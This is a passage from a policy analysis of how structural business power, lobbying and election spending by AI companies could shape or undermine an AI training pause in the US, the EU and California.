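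But the president could also loosen the controls after a private conversation with one chief executive. If an AI pause gave him the same freedom, its opponents would need to persuade only him. A law could instead let the agency tighten the limit alone but require a vote of Congress to loosen it. Companies that wanted to weaken the pause would then need support from both parties in the House and the Senate.

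The wording of that requirement would matter. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes how the original AI Overwatch Act of December 2025 was modelled on arms sales. Under American arms export law, the president notifies Congress of a large sale, and Congress can pass a resolution to stop it, which he can veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way. If a pause used the same terms, its defenders would have to find the votes to block each waiver the president granted. If waivers took effect only after Congress approved them, the companies would have to find the votes.

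Concern about China, which supported chip controls, would also become an argument against a pause that bound only American developers. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at Huang's hearing that she had not met one American, Democrat or Republican, who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That agreement helped chip controls recover each time they were loosened. During a pause, companies could cite the same concern as a reason to start training again. They would lose that argument if China joined the pause, but the two governments could then trade the pause away in the next round of tariff talks.

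Even if loosening the limit required a vote, the executive would still be responsible for enforcing it. The worldwide chip rule of January 2025 was a formal regulation with a compliance date, and the Commerce Department ignored it for 18 months before repealing it.

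## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047: threats to leave

Nvidia won its chip licences with lawyers, lobbyists and meetings with the president. A company can also influence a government without asking for anything, because officials know it could invest and hire elsewhere. AI companies have tried to use this advantage in Europe and California by warning that strict rules would drive them or their engineers away.

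### Being needed

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. A government can forbid them to do things but can't order them to expand. Voters blame politicians for unemployment, so officials look after business before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

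A review in The New York Review of Books welcomed Lindblom's argument that business has a privileged position, because liberal political scientists had treated corporations, unions and churches as the same kind of interest group. The Public Interest describes the opposing view, in which business is one such group and its power varies with public opinion, the economy and the skill of particular companies. Lindblom's critics had a good point, because a privilege that never changes can't explain why business wins some fights and loses others.

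Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke tried to solve that problem in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*. They separate instrumental power, such as lobbying, donations and jobs for former officials, from structural power, which comes from a company's place in the economy. They also argue that a company can use its structural power deliberately. How much structural power it has depends on its "outside option", meaning what it would still earn if it defied the regulator.

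They tested this on the bank rescues of October 2008, when the American and British governments both wanted their healthy banks to accept public capital along with the weak ones. American banks had far better access to the Treasury, yet only Britain's HSBC, which earned about a fifth of its profits at home, refused. Wells Fargo was just as healthy, but nearly all its business was American. When its chief executive objected, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned that they would declare the bank short of capital the next day. Wells Fargo took the money. The American government later made about $3 billion from share rights in three banks that had not needed help, while the British government ended up owning parts of the weakest banks and had a paper loss of £32 billion by 2012.

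HSBC could refuse because it did not need Britain much. By the same reasoning, a government has more bargaining power than an AI company that earns most of its income from that government's citizens. The evidence is a handful of banks in one crisis, though Deutsche Bank, which earned 27 percent of its income in Germany, also blocked an industry-wide plan there. Woll (2016) draws a different lesson from the rescues, that financial firms had the most power when they collectively did nothing and left governments to carry the burden. AI companies that quietly stopped investing might likewise put more pressure on a government than companies that campaigned.

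Public attention reduces these advantages. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarizes his research as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." According to American Affairs, Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

Public attention can also divide companies. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Britain's large banks stopped defending their common interests after the 2008 crisis, once the government made clear that it would force them to restructure. Each bank concentrated on its own problems instead. AI companies might do the same once they believed a pause was certain, which would make its details easier to settle than whether to pause at all.

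### Europe's AI Act

On May 24, 2023, while European lawmakers were still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply and would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected that the draft might classify models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring additional safety duties, according to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the act, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (DW, 2023).

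The threat was weak, because Google and Microsoft would have taken the customers OpenAI gave up. OpenAI had also just shown that it would make changes to return to a European market. After action by Italy's privacy regulator cut off access to ChatGPT that spring, the company added age checks and privacy notices and restored service within a month. In September 2023 it chose Dublin for its first EU office.

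But OpenAI got much of what it wanted. It had been asking European officials since 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as high risk, and the final law put such models in a separate category with lighter duties. Altman had told Reuters in May that he had heard the draft would be "pulled back". Private lobbying explains this result better than the threat to leave does, though the threat may have helped.

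In July 2025, 46 executives of European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay of the duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. They warned that the rules would make Europe less competitive, but did not threaten to leave. Poland had already suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused a general grace period, Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that month.

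Four months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included amendments to the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates.

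| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
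| Commission's power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

According to the law firm CMS, the official reasons for the delay were late technical standards and slow national authorities. Both problems were real. But industry employees have many seats on the committees that write the standards, so companies had some part in the lateness, much as banks did in the delays to the Dodd-Frank rules.

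The executives had asked to delay both sets of duties, but only one was delayed. The delayed duties would have burdened European manufacturers, banks and employers, on which European governments depend for jobs and taxes. The others bind a few developers, most of them American. Lindblom's theory predicts roughly this result, which didn't require anyone to threaten to leave.

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus even gave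 the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about the safety and security of models and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

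These powers may be weaker in practice than on paper. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, noticed growing pressure in 2025 to apply EU laws so flexibly that they would lose force without any change to their text. American companies can also rely on their own government to threaten Europe for them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law.

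No leading developer has left the EU. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act, but it stayed, and the Act binds it anyway. Meta has withheld some products, including its new image-reading models, which it kept from European users in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. A threat to withhold a product is far more believable than a threat to leave, because Meta earns nearly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and almost none of that depended on those models.

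### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill also forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. It could have held back an individual model, though it was not an AI pause.

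Large parts of the industry fought SB 1047. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, and that technology companies had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. According to the AI Now Institute, eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they were very concerned about the effect on California's "innovation economy".

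Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a threshold based on a model's size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not say that companies would leave, though he began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

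A year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which is hard to reconcile with his reasons for the veto. Newsom could fairly answer that a crude threshold does less harm when it triggers only reporting, and that a panel of experts he appointed after the veto had recommended transparency rules. But fear of losing the industry explains the difference between the two decisions at least as well.

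OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but the law he blamed was about schools and transgender students, and he supported SB 1047. Some rich Californians did leave over a proposed tax on billionaires, which they could avoid by moving because it depended on where a person lived. Google stayed, but Larry Page, one of its co-founders, reportedly moved companies he owned out of the state shortly before January 1, 2026, the date the proposal would have used to determine residency.

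Even a weak threat to leave can help a company. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's legal restructuring. OpenAI denied the report. When Attorney General Rob Bonta allowed the restructuring in October, he presented OpenAI's promise to stay as one of the concessions he had won. Companies that don't want to move can also ask Washington for preemption, a federal law that overrides the state's.

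### When a company could really leave

These rules cost companies much less than a pause would. A developer can publish a safety plan for much less than it would cost to move, so the fact that nobody left over SB 53 or the AI Act is weak evidence of what companies would do if a government stopped them from building their next model.

What they could do depends on what they would need to take with them.

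| What a developer needs | How fast it can move abroad | Who could prevent the move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Hours, over the internet | The home government, if it controls exports of models |
| Staff | Months, and some would refuse | The new country's immigration authorities |
| Chips | Weeks, or the company can rent others | The US government, through export licences |
| Power supply | It can't move, and a replacement can take years | Utilities and local governments abroad |
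| Customers | They can't move | The government that regulates sales to them |

Staff are more mobile than they look, but moving abroad is harder than changing employers. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. Those jobs would have been in the same country, and usually in the same city. A move abroad would separate people from their families and homes, and the best researchers could find other work without moving.

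Power supply keeps existing data centers where they are but draws new ones overseas. American companies are helping to build a complex in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach 5 gigawatts, several times the demand of the largest AI data centers now running. A company could train a model there without moving its headquarters or most of its staff, because engineers can control the chips remotely. It could expand abroad without announcing that it was leaving.

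Unlike Europe or California, the United States could use export licences to keep Nvidia's chips out of any data center that helped a developer evade an AI pause. This would work only while foreign chips remained much worse, and only if officials wanted to use the licences against American companies. They have already dropped the control on exporting model parameters, which was another way to stop a developer from moving abroad.

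The customers matter most, so it is important whether a law covers where a model is trained or where it is offered. A company could escape a pause that applied only to training inside a country by training elsewhere. The AI Act mainly regulates market access. It binds any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it, so moving the training would not avoid the law.

Suppose a pause costs a company $20 billion a year, as in the first section's example, and moving its training abroad costs $30 billion once. If the law covers only domestic training, moving pays for itself in a year and a half. If the law also bars a company from selling in the country when it trains above the limit anywhere, moving also costs the company its profits in that country. Moving then pays for itself in two years if those profits are $5 billion a year, but never does if they are $25 billion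 a year.

A small market therefore can't enforce a pause alone, while the United States probably could, and the EU might. Europe has plenty of customers but little of the industry, so an EU pause would mostly control what companies sold there. They could still train a more capable model in Texas and use it for their own research. If the danger begins with training or internal use, a ban on sales alone would not prevent it. A pause law would need the broader condition, which covers everything a company sells, and inspectors to find out what it was training abroad.

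Another government would also have to be willing to host the company, and some would be, for the same reasons California wanted to keep it. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Lindblom's theory to explain how Brandenburg's government treated Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had built a large factory there. Countries competing for data centers could be just as accommodating. A treaty that included the likely hosts would make threats to leave much less credible, as the ozone treaty's trade rules did for makers of CFCs.

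### Growth and share prices

A national government that imposed a pause would worry more about companies stopping their investment than about them moving. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, despite being only about 4 percent of the economy. That figure overstates the dependence because the US imports much of the equipment, and imports don't count toward domestic output. Economists at Goldman Sachs later argued that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025 once they subtracted imports. Furman also thought that lower interest rates and electricity prices would have made up some of the difference without the boom.

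The amounts have grown since then. The four largest spenders invested about $96 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a little over 1 percent of quarterly US output. Imports and construction abroad would reduce the effect on growth considerably. But growth depends on the change in spending, so a pause could slow growth without ending investment. If spending stopped rising, its contribution to growth would disappear. If it fell by half, it would subtract about 1.3 percent from output, before adjusting for imports and construction abroad.

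Share prices are a larger problem. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related stocks had produced 75 percent of the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a fall as large as the dot-com crash of 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. Many of those households have retirement accounts and vote, so a crash could make a pause a matter of what Wilson called majoritarian politics.

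The White House's stated reasons for resisting limits fit Lindblom's theory. Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. The AI Now Institute notes that he ordered officials to revoke policies that hindered American AI innovation soon after he took office in 2025. When technology executives called for regulation in September 2026, neither Trump nor Congress hurried to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

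Lobbying alone can't easily explain why Trump would refuse limits that leading executives were requesting. But those executives may have wanted less regulation than they seemed to. The Associated Press found it unclear how much oversight they would accept, and other companies, such as Nvidia, had been asking for the opposite. Trump may also sincerely believe that slowing down would help China, and structural power can work through such beliefs.

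### Whether a pause would weaken the industry

A smaller AI industry would have less structural power. If a pause lasted long enough for investors and engineers to move on, a president could disappoint AI companies without much effect on employment. The companies would also depend more on selling existing models to domestic customers and so, like Wells Fargo, would find it harder to defy the government. Callander's argument that regulators are racing an industry's growth supports this, and is a reason to pause early.

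A recession would have the opposite effect, and it would come first. Officials considering a pause fear causing a recession, but once one had begun, the companies could promise that lifting the pause would end it. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel argued that business has more political influence when Americans worry about the economy and less when they take prosperity for granted. Congress passed many of its major environmental and safety laws in the prosperous years around 1970. After the recession of 1973 to 1975, business lobbies regained their strength, and in 1978 they defeated a proposed consumer protection agency.

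Vogel's theory also gives advocates of a pause less reason to take comfort in Culpepper's. Public attention weakens business when the public opposes what business wants. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, but they answered during a boom. In a recession, voters might pay just as much attention to the pause but want it lifted.

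The slump would probably matter more than the shrinking industry for the first two or three years. Its size would depend on what the pause covered. If companies could still sell existing models, they would keep much of their revenue. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, as it did sharply in 2001 after the dot-com crash. That recession was mild, although unemployment kept rising until 2003. A limit that first held training at its current scale, then tightened on dates fixed in advance, would give investors time to adjust. It would also give the companies time to lobby against each step before it took effect, while they were still large.

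## Lobbying and election money in US AI policy, 2025 and 2026

The industry can also build political strength before a pause begins. Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, argues that regulators must learn what rules a new technology needs before its industry grows too strong to regulate. This is difficult because most of a technology's effects appear only after many people use it, and by then the industry is rich. He also expects companies to know more about the harms than officials do and to withhold that information. He cites the cryptocurrency industry as a warning, since it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

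Callander measures a group's political power by the votes it can deliver, directly or through donations and advertising. That power depends on the group's numbers (how many voters work in the industry or for its suppliers), message (how much sympathy it gets from the public), money, and coverage (whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count).

The leading developers employ few people, so most voters who depend on them build data centers, make equipment or sell products that run on AI models. Construction workers might lose jobs within months and blame the pause, but after a few years most would have found other work. The industry's message is its weak point, since two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters in November 2026 that AI would do society more harm than good, but a pause could improve it. Companies that people resent for moving too fast could present themselves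 as employers the government had shut down, and each year without a disaster would make them sound more reasonable.

The industry's political spending during a pause would depend on what the pause covered. A company that could still sell existing models would save the cost of training new ones, so it might have more to spend on politics at first. The leading developers are clustered around San Francisco, where their employees' votes decide few elections. Data centers have brought the industry into Texas, Georgia and Ohio, but so far they have also created opposition there.

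A pause on training would also slow officials' learning. If they learn mainly from seeing models used, they would learn more about existing models but little about the next ones. Advocates of a pause would answer that using a possibly uncontrollable system is a bad way to learn about it. Callander accepts that regulators should hold an industry back when laboratories can reveal the harms in advance, but he thinks laboratories usually can't.

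He suggests that legislators give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, and asks how different finance would look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s. When he wrote this in April 2025, the Trump administration was already trying to empty the bureau of staff, which weakened the example. He also suggests splitting the industry, so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most jobs and public sympathy. AI companies have since split without regulators' help, first over state laws and then over elections.

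### The fight over state laws

States have passed most of the AI rules in the United States, so the industry's main request in Washington became federal preemption of those rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in them has to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in grants for internet access. The Senate parliamentarian, who judges what qualifies, allowed it, which surprised lobbyists on both sides.

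The moratorium would have overridden state rules without putting federal ones in their place, which was more than most companies had publicly requested. One lobbyist quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called it a "fluke" that came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The lobbyist said the larger companies wanted the same thing but worried about looking greedy. Still, a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for the moratorium, and a group that Meta had funded bought advertisements supporting it. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

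The opponents included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general, according to *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first supported a moratorium but turned against it because she feared for state laws that protect children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. With every Democrat against the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once it was going to lose, few senators had anything to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

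Supporters of preemption did not give up. The table lists their main attempts.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A 10-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| November 2025 | A moratorium in the annual defense bill | It did not become law |
| December 2025 | An executive order tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some federal grants to states with "onerous" ones | In force |
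| February 2026 | The White House calls a Republican's AI safety bill in Utah "unfixable" | The bill died in the state senate |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would freeze state laws for three years | A narrower bill followed in July |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |

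Representative Doris Matsui (2025) and others wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose the defense bill's version of a freeze on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the same kind of freeze.

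Preemption's supporters lost or stalled whenever they needed a vote in Congress and did somewhat better without one. After the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 and plans to bring the bill back.

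Preemption would not threaten a federal pause, but its opponents could use the same methods that were used to seek preemption. The most worrying is the budget bill, because it avoids the filibuster. In 2025, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, but the bill still lowered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding limit. If an agency enforced a pause, 51 senators could cut much of its funding without amending the pause.

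### What the companies report spending

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record for the company. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older technology companies still spend more. Google regularly reports over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

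Sources disagree on these totals. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' spending at about $7.5 million, although their own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two use the lobbying law's. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously account for $1.7 million. The watchdog may have counted some payments to outside lobbying firms separately. Infobae also puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million, while The News International reported more than $3 million.

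Comparable totals for safety groups are hard to find. Many are small charities, and US tax law limits how much a charity may lobby. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. That isn't quite right, because Anthropic, whose chief executive has asked for binding rules, outspent OpenAI. But lobbying reports list only the subjects a company discussed. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), they don't show which side the company took on each provision, or whether it got what it wanted.

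Government action seems to be one reason for the increase. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and rules for releasing new models became a main subject of lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Companies also wanted help with data centers, so some of the money was unrelated to limits on AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support.

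The three companies together spent less than $10 million that quarter, the amount that moved the odds of repeal by one percentage point in the first section's worked example. If a pause cost each of them billions of dollars a year, it would justify spending many times more, so their current budgets are a poor guide to what they would spend then.

### Two networks of super PACs

Both sides have spent much more on elections. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First began a few months later to oppose it and wants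 stricter rules. Much of its money comes from Anthropic and Anthropic's employees. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
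| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 percent | 59 percent |

Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Leading the Future's Republican candidate later lost one of them, the Senate race in Mississippi, to the Democrat.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

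Leading the Future had punished Bores for regulating AI, which may have frightened other legislators, but the seat did not go to an ally of the group. Bores lost despite nearly twice as much spending on his side. The race also angered safety advocates and OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped plans for another $25 million gift.

Both networks became more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest late exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million there to help the Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

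### Why federal filings give lower totals

The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) found only $72.3 million in federal filings up to November 6, even with other AI groups included. Super PACs on the industry's side accounted for $27.9 million, about half of what Leading the Future alone was said to have spent. The remaining $44.4 million came from Public First's super PACs and from groups that campaign against the power of AI companies, some with union money.

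Most of the gap probably comes from what the filings leave out. Gage's figures cover only independent expenditures, which pay for advertisements and other messages urging people to vote for or against a candidate. They exclude salaries, polling and gifts to other groups. Federal filings also omit state elections, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. He later supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

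Nonprofit groups account for another part of the gap between election filings and news reports of spending. A nonprofit can advertise about AI and praise a member of Congress by name, and much of that spending never appears in federal election records. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network, on condition that the money not go to elections. The filings also lag, since the groups' last reports on the election were not due until December 3. In South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in the filings when news reports gave $4.8 million.

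### What the win rates leave out

A network can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. In a hypothetical case, if it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance, it should expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future's record looks much like this example. According to Gage, it lost all three of the competitive general election races it picked.

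Public First took more risks, but its record mostly reflects the national result. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November. The network's Democratic candidates won and most of its Republican candidates lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska among the exceptions. Gage gives the same warning about two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. All 11 candidates they opposed lost, but most were Republicans in a very bad year for the party.

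Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was among the candidates Leading the Future helped most, and after the election he called for "federal guardrails".

In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded that campaign advertising and contact persuade almost nobody in general elections, where most voters follow their party. The effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. If the same is true of AI industry spending, Leading the Future was right to fight Bores in a primary and wasted most of what it spent on Graham.

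### Access and the text of bills

Money given to a candidate in a safe seat makes more sense if the donor wants access. Kalla and Broockman also tested whether donors get more access, in a 2016 paper. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Some offices expected local constituents, and others expected local campaign donors. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times more likely to attend when they expected donors.

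Meeting a lawmaker doesn't guarantee a vote, and nobody has shown that either AI network's money changed a bill. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who got nearly $600,000 in help from Leading the Future, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", but he represents a district near Silicon Valley and may already have held that view. Donations made outside the super PACs probably bring more access than the super PACs do. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

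The industry can also get access to policymakers without donating. House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025 to develop policy "in partnership with the innovation community", according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025). Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) objected to the commission's leaders. One of them, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, later won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First, so both sides of the industry had reason to expect a hearing. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Democratic leaders not to let anyone who takes money from technology super PACs lead a committee that writes AI rules, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

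Access to policymakers helps a company more when it wants to stop a bill than when it wants to pass one. Once an AI pause was law, its defenders would have the advantage of only needing to block a repeal, and companies would find access most useful in smaller decisions about waivers and definitions, where Nvidia did so well.

### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 3, 2027. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which is possible because Josh Hawley and a few other Republicans already want stricter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

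Trump opposes binding limits on AI, so his veto is the main obstacle to a pause before January 2029. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, thinks Congress isn't close to having the votes to override it. He recommends ways around it, such as popular measures against the theft of AI models, clauses in defense and spending bills, Senate votes on nominees, and hearings where company staff must answer under oath. But he doubts these would be enough without another frightening accident, and he wants advocates to draft bills now so they are ready if one happens. The push for chip controls after the Nvidia scandal supports this advice, because it moved quickly with bills Congress had already written.

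The bill with the best prospects in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would regulate AI development without pausing it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, drawing on a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In return, states could not add new obligations in those areas.

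Trahan is rewriting it. In November she proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would remain in force if it protected people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new ones with little human help.

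Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would be easy in the House, where Democrats don't need his vote. In the Senate, losing him could make it harder to find the four Republicans, and companies that wanted a single national standard would have less reason to support the bill. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said in December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

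The change matters for a pause because a state might impose one before Congress does. A federal minimum standard would probably leave in place a California law that halted the largest training runs. The July version might not have blocked such a law, since it covered only transparency, audits and incident reports. But companies would surely have argued in court that it did.

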